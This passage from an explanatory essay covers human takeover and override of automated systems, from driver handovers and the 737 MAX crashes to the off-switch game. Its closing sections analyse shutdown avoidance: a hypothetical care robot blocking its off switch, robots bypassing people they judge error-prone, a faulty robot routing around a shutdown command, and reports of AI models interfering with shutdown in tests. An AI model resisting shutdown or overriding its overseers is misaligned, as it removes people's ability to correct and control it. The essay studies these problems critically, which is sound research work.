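It therefore keeps falling until *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*. If a 40 m gap is closing at 10 m/s, the driver must brake at more than 2.5 m/s² relative to the car ahead before the number starts to rise, but half of that is enough to avoid a collision. If the driver brakes at 2 m/s², the number will fall briefly, but the driver will still avoid a collision.

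So the 78.5% means that the danger often peaks after the car has recorded the handover as complete, not that four in five drivers took over badly. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), a simulator study of the same moments, also treats the first seconds after handover as a period of higher risk. If emergency braking support switched off along with the automation, the driver would lose it just when they might need it.

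### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which was about process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate a task because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but leave the operator the parts they couldn't work out how to automate, including dealing with failures of the automation.

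Bainbridge argued that manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a machine may handle it like a beginner. But people take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators also lose their knowledge of how the process behaves, since they build it up by controlling the process and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted that the first generation of monitors relied on skills they had acquired as manual operators, which later generations would not have.

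Laboratory studies of vigilance had already shown that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour. Even an alert operator needs time to get a feel for the current state of the process, so at some plants operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Automatic control can make taking over harder by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the fault until the controller can no longer compensate.

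The better the automation, the less practice its supervisor gets, so Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest spending on training. She suggested regular manual control, or simulators where that was impossible. Riek and Howard's practice handovers follow the same logic. In the driving studies, people took over one second faster the second time, which fits her view. But this only shows improvement within an experiment, and doesn't measure how much skill a driver loses over five years of letting the car drive.

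Bainbridge's argument undermines the claim that a designer can count on a human as a dependable backup while removing everything that kept the human ready. Even if the argument is right, automation may still prevent more accidents than rusty skills cause.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots train for takeovers more than almost anyone, yet two Boeing 737 MAX crews lost their aircraft to an automatic function they had the means to disconnect. Boeing had added this function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter the nose's tendency to pitch up at steep angles. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It originally relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could repeat it five seconds later.

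Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, describes the sequence. The left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches under his thumb. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short.

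The override was a pair of cutout switches between the pilots that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* recounts that a different crew had used them on the same aircraft the night before and landed safely. That crew had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit as an extra observer. The crew of flight 610 did not use the switches. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the stabiliser moved in bursts that stopped whenever the captain trimmed, so it did not look like the continuous runaway that pilots learn to recognise. On older 737s, pulling back hard on the column would also have halted automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that function for MCAS.

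Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it promptly. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, faulted that assumption and the official guidance that permitted it. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, called the combination "the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator", HeraldNet reported. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session, while federal guidance assumed four seconds.

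Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, and killed all 157 people on board. By then Boeing had told airlines about the cutout switches, and this crew used them to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The pilots then had to turn the stabiliser by hand with a wheel beside their seats. But the engines were still near take-off power, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. Flight data in Ethiopia's preliminary report indicate that the crew then reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down one last time.

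The two takeovers failed at different steps. The Lion Air crew had the strength and altitude to recover but didn't understand what was causing the problem. The Ethiopian crew identified the right switches but then couldn't gain physical control. They might have kept the wheel usable by reducing thrust early, and American and French investigators criticised Ethiopia's final report for saying too little about the crew's performance. Still, it is a poor override if it works only when a crew facing several alarms also remembers to slow down.

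Boeing says its redesigned MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the column. The last change matters most for takeover because pilots already pull back when the nose drops, so they no longer need to diagnose the problem before they can override the system.

### Corrections short of a full takeover

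Many situations call for much less than full control. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) proposes that designers support small, temporary corrections as a function in their own right. His main example is a lorry's brake assistant, which prevents rear-end collisions. It may brake needlessly when cars merge closely in front of the lorry from a slip road, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann would give them a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it switches back on and signals that it has done so.

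Herrmann argues that an emergency stop is a bad substitute for taking over a moving machine, because restarting is slow and costly, so people put up with a machine that is doing the wrong thing. He ranks interventions by the mental effort they take. With a self-parking car, the least demanding is to pause it while children pass. Steering it by hand for a moment takes more effort, and changing a setting, such as how far it stays from a tree, takes more still. Higher levels involve experimenting with the settings, making changes that take effect later, and making changes that affect several machines at once. He derived the ranking from a theory of how people plan actions and has not tested it on users.

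The automatic return is attractive but risky. A brake assistant that switches itself back on restores a protection, but a steering system that did so could start turning the wheel while the driver still believed she was in charge. Herrmann requires the machine to make its return obvious, which helps, but having a person confirm the return would be safer for anything that steers or lifts.

Some machines never hand over completely, because the person and the robot control the same motion together. A powered wheelchair or prosthetic arm often has to work this way. Guptasarma and Kennedy (2023), in *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots*, give the example of a robotic arm that moves in seven ways and a joystick that moves in two. Software has to fill in the rest, and in the system they cite it does so according to how confident it is about the user's goal. A common way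 to blend the two commands is a weighted average:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{person}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

Here *α* runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. If a wheelchair user steers 20 degrees left, the software steers straight ahead, and *α* is 0.5, the chair turns 10 degrees left. This can help a user with a shaky hand steer smoothly through a doorway. But if the user steers left around a post and the software steers right, the average of the two may drive the chair into the post.

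Guptasarma and Kennedy warn that partial autonomy may weaken the user's sense of control, which is hard to measure outside simple laboratory tasks. Users do react to poor control, though. The nearer to the shoulder a person has lost an arm, the more likely they are to prefer a passive prosthesis to a powered one, largely because powered ones are hard to control. The upper limit on *α* matters most for override because, if *α* can reach 1, the user's joystick may do nothing when they disagree most with the machine.

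### Robots that request help

In the examples so far, either a person noticed the problem or a fixed rule triggered the warning. A robot can also learn when to call someone. Calling too often wastes the person's time, but Gao and colleagues point out that going without necessary help can undermine safety.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses this trade-off with a method for robots that learn from human demonstrations. The robot calls a person when its state is novel or risky. It detects novelty by running several copies of its learned policy, each trained slightly differently, and checking how much their chosen actions disagree. It treats a state as risky when a separate model estimates a low chance of finishing the task. The risk check catches familiar situations where the robot still tends to fail, such as the last few millimetres of fitting a ring over a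 peg.

The supervisor chooses roughly how often the robot may call for help, and the software sets its thresholds to match. Control returns to the robot once the actions it would choose are close to the person's and the estimated risk has dropped well below the level that triggered the call. The gap between the two risk levels keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth.

In a study with ten people, each participant supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved performance on the game by 58% and the robots' performance by 80%. The study was small, and its setting was forgiving because a robot arm holding a ring can wait for help. A car at 30 m/s travels 30 m for every second that nobody responds. The method also can't request help with a danger that neither check detects, such as when all the copies confidently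 make the same mistake.

### Remote assistance and the San Francisco blackout

Driverless taxi services apply the same idea to whole fleets. When a Waymo car's software can't interpret a scene reliably, it sends a request to a remote worker, who might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path. The software still controls the car, so nobody has to steer it over a mobile network, where a delay of 0.3 s would put a car at motorway speed 9 m ahead of where its remote driver saw it.

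On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers stood in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

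Some invented figures show how quickly a blackout can overwhelm the workers who answer cars' questions. If 1,000 cars each send one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight workers are busy at any time. If a blackout makes every car send a question every five minutes, 100 workers are needed. A company that staffs for an ordinary day, even generously, can't keep up. ThriftyDAgger's limit on calls would also have trouble, because thresholds tuned on ordinary days depend on strange situations arriving one at a time.

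### Four requirements that engineers can test

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for human-robot teams from standards and research, and puts status displays, alerts, overrides and failure responses in separate categories. That is a sensible way to write a specification, but the 737 MAX's alarms and cutout switches both worked, and each would have passed a test on its own. The following requirements are useful only if engineers test them together, on people who don't know what is about to happen.

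The machine should always show who is in control. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes an interface for rescue robots that changes the colour of the whole screen with the control mode, for example blue when the robot is autonomous and orange when the operator is driving. The interface also shows how old each camera image is. Engineers can test such a display by interrupting people at random moments and asking them who is steering. Any silent switch-off, like the one before the guardrail crash, should count as a failure.

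Warnings should come early enough for people who react slowly. A warning based on the average takeover time of 2.72 s gives enough time to roughly half of drivers at best. Tests should include people holding phones and every other alarm that the same fault would trigger, and a warning should pass only if it leaves enough time for about the slowest person in a hundred.

The transfer should have a time limit, measured until the person has stabilized the machine, not just touched the controls. Wang and Zhou's recordings suggest measuring for at least five seconds after the automation switches off, since about a quarter of the closing conflicts had not resolved by then. Protective functions such as emergency braking should stay on throughout.

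Finally, the machine needs a safe state that it can reach if nobody responds. In Tomzig and colleagues' simulator, the car stopped after 30 seconds, much like a category 1 stop. That is acceptable on an empty country road, but in the middle lane of a motorway it recreates the danger that made takeover necessary. So the test has to cover where the machine stops as well as whether it stops. For a fleet, engineers should leave every car's takeover request unanswered at once and see whether the cars can clear the junctions without help.

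## Who may override a robot, and should it ever decline?

Overriding a robot involves several powers, and it makes sense to give them to different people. When a driverless taxi requests help, a trained worker should answer, not a pedestrian, but a pedestrian may have a good reason to make the taxi stop.

### Stopping, redirecting and changing the settings

Stopping ends the robot's motion. Redirecting changes what it does next, and includes everything from "use the other cup" to steering it with a joystick. Changing the settings alters how it behaves from then on, such as its top speed, its grip force or the list of people it obeys. For the care robot, a sensible division would be:

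| Person | Stop | Redirect | Change settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Yes | Personal preferences |
| Owner | Yes | Yes, but not to force the user | Yes, except safety limits |
| Carer | Yes | For care the user accepts | With the user's agreement |
| Bystander | Yes | No | No |
| Emergency services | Yes | To free someone or clear the way | No |
| Manufacturer | For a dangerous fault | No | Safety limits and updates |

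Almost anyone may stop the robot because stopping it takes no knowledge and a needless stop usually does little harm. Suppose a needless stop wastes £5 of somebody's time and an injury costs £50,000. Stopping the robot is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing an injury, and a neighbour who hears a shout can tell that the chance is higher than that. Redirecting the robot is riskier because it lets a person use the machine instead of only halting it. A burglar who could redirect a care robot could use its strength and find out from it where the medicines are.

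*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, makes a similar distinction between residents and visitors. A robot should not show a delivery driver around the house, hand over household items or share information about the residents. But when a correction arrives partway through a task, the robot should drop the old command and carry out only the new one.

The person redirecting the robot may not be in the house. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey about household robots, included a robot that a hired professional steers remotely and can log in to whenever it is on. The user schedules the chores and can turn the robot off at the power switch, so the switch must work whatever the professional is doing.

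Changes to a robot's settings need the tightest control because they last after the person who made them has left. Anyone who can edit the list of people the robot obeys can take away everyone else's power to redirect it. A manufacturer's overnight update could do the same without anyone in the house noticing, which is a good reason to require the owner's approval for updates.

### Checking who is giving the command

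If only some people may redirect a robot, it has to authenticate commands, which means checking that they come from a person or device entitled to give them. Authentication matters most for commands sent by radio or over a network, because the sender could be anywhere and may be next to a different robot from the one she means to control.

But the check takes time. If somebody needs three seconds to enter a code, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 4.5 m before the stop command is sent. People also forget codes and badges, or hand over to temporary staff who were never registered. In its 2023 guide to securing industrial control systems, NIST, the US standards institute, advises controlling access strictly without hampering people's interaction with the machine. It calls any security measure that impairs safety "unacceptable".

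One way to reconcile the two is to authenticate the device in advance instead of the person at the moment of danger. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and colleagues, 2024) describes a portable stop switch that workers can carry between factory cells. Its radio link is encrypted and authenticated, and the system hands the connection over from one cell to the next. With the timer described earlier, a failed check also stops the robot, because the robot halts when it no longer receives valid messages.

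The stop button on a robot's body needs no login, because anyone who can reach it could be hurt by the robot. It is better to check for authorization when someone restarts the robot. A remote command that stops a whole fleet needs a stricter check, because a mistake could leave a thousand taxis stopped in junctions. Firefighters are harder to provide for, because they may need to redirect a taxi as well as stop it, for example to move it off a hose, and they can't carry credentials for every company's cars. They can establish who they are by phoning the operator, but that may take minutes.

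### When the user and the owner disagree

The person a robot looks after often doesn't own it. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, that received 325 responses. One case was about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself and whose doctor has told her to quit drinking. The other was about Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old man who has had a stroke and wants junk food.

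More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who answered "always" for a patient's own robot switched to "never" for somebody else's. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

This was an online poll of volunteers, so its percentages are a poor guide to public opinion. The switching is more informative because the same people answered both versions. If designers followed these answers, Emma's freedom to drink would depend on whether she could afford a robot. Owning a robot is a good reason to let someone sell it or send it for repair, but a weak reason to let them decide what another adult may drink.

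In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2016) studied such conflicts through 21 focus groups with 123 older people, family carers and paid carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The groups discussed four invented cases and mostly looked for a compromise first. When none was possible, older people tended to think the user's wishes should prevail, while paid carers were the least willing to give way.

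The main exception was serious danger. In one case, Louis falls about once a week and doesn't want the robot to alert his daughters-in-law, although he once lay on the floor for hours. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should summon help anyway. Many would let him adjust the alert by choosing whom it goes to and, within narrow limits, how long the robot waits, but would not let him disable it.

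Some participants justified such limits by assuming that the user had accepted them before the robot arrived. This justification is reasonable if the user could have said no, but much weaker if the alternative was a care home. Draper and Sorell also point out that a carer who wants to hide poor care could pressure an older person into switching off the robot's monitoring, so a person who uses an override may be acting on someone else's wishes.

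The study has limits. Draper and Sorell wrote the cases to bring out conflicts between values they had already chosen, did not count how many participants held each view, and left out homes with several users.

### Orders a robot might decline

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine that always obeys can be unsafe, but that people should be able to overrule many of its refusals. Under their scheme, a user can overrule a refusal that protects the user, but not one that protects other people. The user can overrule a refusal that protects the robot or saves it effort only in an emergency. The user can also insist on something illegal or unethical after accepting liability for it.

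A command that would injure a third person is the clearest case for refusal, because that person hasn't agreed to the risk. Accepting liability settles who pays afterwards but doesn't prevent the injury. The scheme is therefore too permissive about illegal orders. In one of its examples, a passenger forces a taxi to make an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital. That may be justifiable on an empty street, but on a busy one it also endangers others, and the passenger shouldn't be able to override the taxi's refusal.

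Slavkovik and colleagues are also inconsistent about danger to the user. They say that nobody should be able to overrule a robot guide dog that refuses to lead its owner in front of a car running a red light, yet their summary table lets users overrule refusals made for their own safety. The two positions can be reconciled by requiring users to understand the risk before they overrule the robot. The owner doesn't know about the car, so the dog's refusal protects the choice she would make if she did.

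How a robot refuses also matters. In a scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor orders a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can say that it is worried, or it can say that the lift is unsafe and offer to fetch a dolly. Both replies prevent an accident, but with the second, the robot doesn't pretend to have feelings and the supervisor still gets the crate moved. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a machine similarly proposes alternatives or asks for clarification, and overrides the instruction only if necessary.

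If the man in the chair refuses his tablets and his carer orders the robot to make him take them, the robot can bring the tablets and repeat the reminder, but it should decline to use force. HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, which draws on a literature review and expert focus groups, takes the same position. The robot should also refuse an order to withhold his lunch until he gives in. Draper and Sorell's participants were alarmed by a robot that refused to help a woman until she said please, partly because a user who depends on a robot can come to harm when it withdraws help.

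In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) asked 524 people, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese, to judge a human or robot nurse whose patient refused medication. Participants found it more acceptable for the nurse to respect the refusal than to reject it, but they rated the nurse who respected it as less competent and trustworthy. A manufacturer that wants its robot to seem competent therefore has some incentive to make it insist. The paper also describes earlier experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues, in which people judged forced medication less acceptable from a robot than from a human. If a patient may be too confused to decide, the carer should call a doctor, because neither an order nor a refusal from the robot can settle whether the patient is able to decide.

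Children should be able to stop a robot and, if a parent allows it, redirect it within limits that the children shouldn't be able to change. Repeatedly stopping a toy robot is only a nuisance, but switching a moving car to manual driving could kill someone, so the car should ignore that command from a child even though it should accept it from the owner.

A robot told to stop while moving may have a good reason to delay cutting its power, but not to continue its task. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the safe state after an emergency stop as balanced standing, not a powerless collapse. A person still decides whether the robot stops, even if its design determines how. A robot should be allowed to decline orders to act but not orders to stop, because refusing to fetch something leaves things roughly as they were, while refusing to stop imposes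 the robot's choice on everyone nearby.

### Limits that a pilot can or cannot push through

Designers can also build in a refusal as a fixed limit. Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether a trained pilot should be able to exceed one. Airbus largely introduced its computerised limits with the A320 in 1988 and made them standard on later aircraft, according to Airbus (2023). In normal operation, the pilot can't exceed 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity), however hard they pull the stick. Airways, an aviation magazine, describes Boeing's approach as "command, don't constrain". On Boeing's 777, warnings sound and the controls grow heavier near the limit, but the pilot can still exceed it.

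Aviation Today (1999) covered both sides of the debate over whether pilots should be able to exceed an aircraft's programmed limits. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for a pilots' association, noted that an aircraft that can withstand about 3.8 g has reserve strength that an Airbus pilot can't use, even though overstressing the airframe does less damage than hitting a mountain. He wanted a button that would add half a g with each press. Supporters of his view cited a China Airlines 747 that fell about six miles over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew exceeded 5 g while recovering, which tore off parts of the tail, but they landed in San Francisco.

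John Lauber of Airbus replied that his company's system would have traded height for speed early enough to prevent that dive. He also argued that hard limits let pilots get more out of the aircraft, safely and consistently. A pilot about to hit the ground can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about a stall. The computers then find the best climbing angle and add thrust, so the aircraft loses less height than it would under manual control. Lauber said that an extra half g might turn a developing stall into a real one, and that there were no data for designing training on such a button. He conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every situation.

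The disagreement is about whether the designer or the pilot is more likely to be wrong in an emergency. Hard limits suit dangers that designers understand well and sensors measure reliably. In the 737 MAX crashes, the measurement was wrong and a protective function acted on it. A care robot's grip force should probably have a hard limit, since the robot never needs to grip the man hard enough to bruise him and its operators lack a pilot's training. Its walking speed could have a soft limit, because it might need to move faster to get him out of a burning house.

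### When a robot that infers preferences does better

Fixed limits cover only the dangers that designers foresaw. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a robot that instead works out what the person wants and may disobey an order that doesn't serve it. The person knows their own preferences but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The chance that they order action *a* grows with its value to them, *Q*(*a*):

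$$P(a) \propto e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

The larger *β* is, the more random the orders. The robot learns the preferences from past orders, and its "autonomy advantage" is the average value it gains by acting on its estimate instead of obeying:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\,R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{order})\,]$$

Suppose one cup is worth 1 to the man, another is worth 0, and *β* is 1. He asks for the better cup 73% of the time. A robot that always obeys earns 0.73 on average, whereas one that has learned his preference always brings the better cup and earns 1. It gains the extra 0.27 by disobeying 27% of his orders. Milli and colleagues proved that, with a correct model, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it always obeys only if the person never errs.

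The result can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the robot can lift the man slowly, at medium speed or fast, and it scores these −1, 0 and 1 for speed. He also cares about comfort, which is 1 at medium speed and 0 otherwise. If he gives speed a weight of 0.5 and comfort a weight of 1, the three lifts are worth −0.5, 1 and 0.5 to him, so he orders the medium one. A robot whose model includes only speed will infer that he prefers either the fastest or the slowest lift. It will choose one of these and lose at least 0.5 compared with obeying, however often he repeats the order.

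Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features that mattered to the person. Robots whose models left out some of those features obeyed too little and could do worse than purely obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than purely obedient ones. Extra features help because they give the robot more ways to make sense of an order that looks like a mistake.

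They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether acting on them would have led it to do as it was told. If they often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did almost no harm to the others' performance after the trial period.

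Some current robots fail to follow instructions for simpler reasons. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, of a kind used to plan robots' actions, on 8,707 illustrated household dilemmas. When a prompt told a model to prioritise a value that conflicted with its usual preference, the model chose the wrong action about 80% of the time. Each scene had about seven possible actions, so if only one was right, random guessing would have been wrong about 85% of the time. The models chose from written options and did not control robots, but the result suggests that a user with the authority to redirect a robot may still not get what they ask for.

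Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. Even a perfect model would be open to the objection that the autonomy advantage measures only how good the outcome is for the person and gives no weight to their having chosen it. Emma might be better off by her own standards if the robot ignored her, and still be right to resent it. The model also treats stop orders like any other order, so a robot built on it could overrule "stop" on the same grounds as "use the other cup".

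## Why would a learning robot let itself be switched off?

A robot may avoid its off switch even if it has no wish to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a care robot earns points only for finishing tasks, one point for each. It has 20 tasks left today, and there is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off after the tenth, so its expected score is 17. If it parks with its back to the wall between tasks, nobody can reach the button, but the detours leave time for only 19 tasks, so its expected score is 19. A program that picks the higher-scoring plan will park against the wall.

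The safety relay in this example still works, and pressing the button would close the brakes. But the software controls where the robot stands, what it displays and what it says, all of which affect whether anyone presses the button.

The same arithmetic can also make a robot seek a shutdown. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds for learning software, points out that if a stopped robot scores zero, it gains by avoiding the off switch when it expects a positive score and by triggering the switch when it expects a negative one. For example, a robot that expects to lose points for breaking plates might switch itself off before washing them.

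Researchers disagree about how widely this reasoning applies. One common argument is that most possible goals are easier for a machine to achieve while it is running, so a machine with an arbitrary goal will probably resist shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what is true of most possible goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may also have goals that favor accepting shutdown, such as respecting people's preferences. Some recent AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, though Thorstad considers this weak evidence that future systems would do so when a catastrophe was at stake. The argument about the care robot doesn't depend on the general claim, because the robot's score counts only tasks.

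### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. It assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but the robot is unsure what that is.

In their game, the robot is considering one action, which is worth *U* to the person. *U* may be positive or negative, and the robot has only a probability for each value. It has three options:

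- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields the average value of *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, by announcing the action and waiting. The person then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

A person who knows *U* and always judges correctly will allow the action only if *U* is positive. Deferring therefore yields *U* when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. The robot's incentive to defer is the difference between this and its best alternative:

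$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Δ is never negative, because removing the bad outcomes can't lower the average. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 over acting if it leaves its switch working, because the person prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

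Deferring is better for the robot only because the person's decision carries information about *U*. If lightning struck the switch half the time, regardless of whether the action was good, waiting would yield 1 on average, compared with 2 for acting at once. A robot that treats the person's decision as equally unrelated to *U* has no reason to wait for it.

### When the person makes mistakes

Real people sometimes stop a robot that is doing well and allow one that is doing badly. If the person makes each mistake with probability *e*, deferring in the example yields

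$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

This beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. The threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. More generally, if the action is good with probability *p*, deferring yields 10(*p* − *e*) and acting yields 10(2*p* − 1), so deferring is better than acting when

$$e < 1 - p$$

A robot that is 99% sure its action is right will bypass anyone who errs more than once in a hundred decisions. If it is completely certain, it will defer only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for the general off-switch game, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for people of limited rationality. A robot must be uncertain to let people switch it off, but uncertainty alone may not be enough.

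Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the incentive becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here *π*′(*U*) measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The left-hand term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's discernment. The right-hand term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

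Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car driving a lone toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But the robot's software estimates its own error rate and the person's. In the worked example, if it puts an elderly man's error rate at 0.45, it will bypass him, even though he is right more often than not and the decision concerns his own body.

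Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants is less useful to the person, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that the robot in their game can learn about *U* only from the person. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

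### When the robot's model is wrong

The proofs assume that the robot's probabilities are correct. Suppose the person errs 5% of the time and the robot in the example wrongly believes that its action has a 99% chance of being good. The robot calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. The correct values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for deferring, so deferring would have been better. The robot's mistaken belief both makes the action dangerous and leads the robot to ignore the person who could have stopped it.

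*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a more serious case. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which, and the robot learns from the person's orders. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the robot scores the −50 as +54. A faulty robot values the gamble at 2 or 54, so it prefers the gamble to the safe action whatever the person orders. In 5% of all cases it loses 50, and these losses outweigh everything the robot could gain in the other cases. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that too.

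Carey then considered a robot hard-coded to obey the shutdown command. The person could now order the safe action and stop any robot that took the gamble anyway, for an average of 0.9. This stopped working when Carey added a path around the only place where the command took effect, because the faulty robot took that path, much as the care robot had parked against the wall.

Carey also found a weakness in Milli and colleagues' test for missing features, in which a robot obeys for a while and checks whether its model predicts the orders. A robot that can't tell two actions apart may pass this test perfectly and then always carry out the worse one, so if shutting down is the better action, the robot will never do it.

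Uncertainty doesn't help either if the machine is unsure only about how to achieve a fixed goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagined a machine programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction but left unsure how to do so. It would willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

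Carey concluded that a small module, simple enough to verify rigorously, should be able to override the rest of the system, as the relay behind an emergency stop button already does. He also wanted the system to have no incentive to remove the module, and preferably a slight incentive to keep it, but designing those incentives is much harder than building the module.

### When each side has private information

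In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. Their example is a software assistant that is about to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely:

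| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though it and the person are both rational and have the same goal.

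Garber and colleagues proved that the machine can always defer without doing worse if the person knows everything the machine knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. In cases between these, giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often. A channel that carries only short messages can have the same effect.

Full communication removes the problem. If the assistant could tell the person which type of code it had, the person would run only compatible code, giving an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. A care robot's sensors produce far more data than anyone could absorb in a few seconds, so designers would have to choose what to show, and grip force would be sensible. The proofs also assume that the robot loses nothing by asking, which is untrue if it is already halfway through a lift.

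### What robots learn from interruptions

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but many robots learn over thousands of attempts, some of which people interrupt. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong showed that these interruptions can teach a robot the wrong lesson even if its designers gave it the right goal.

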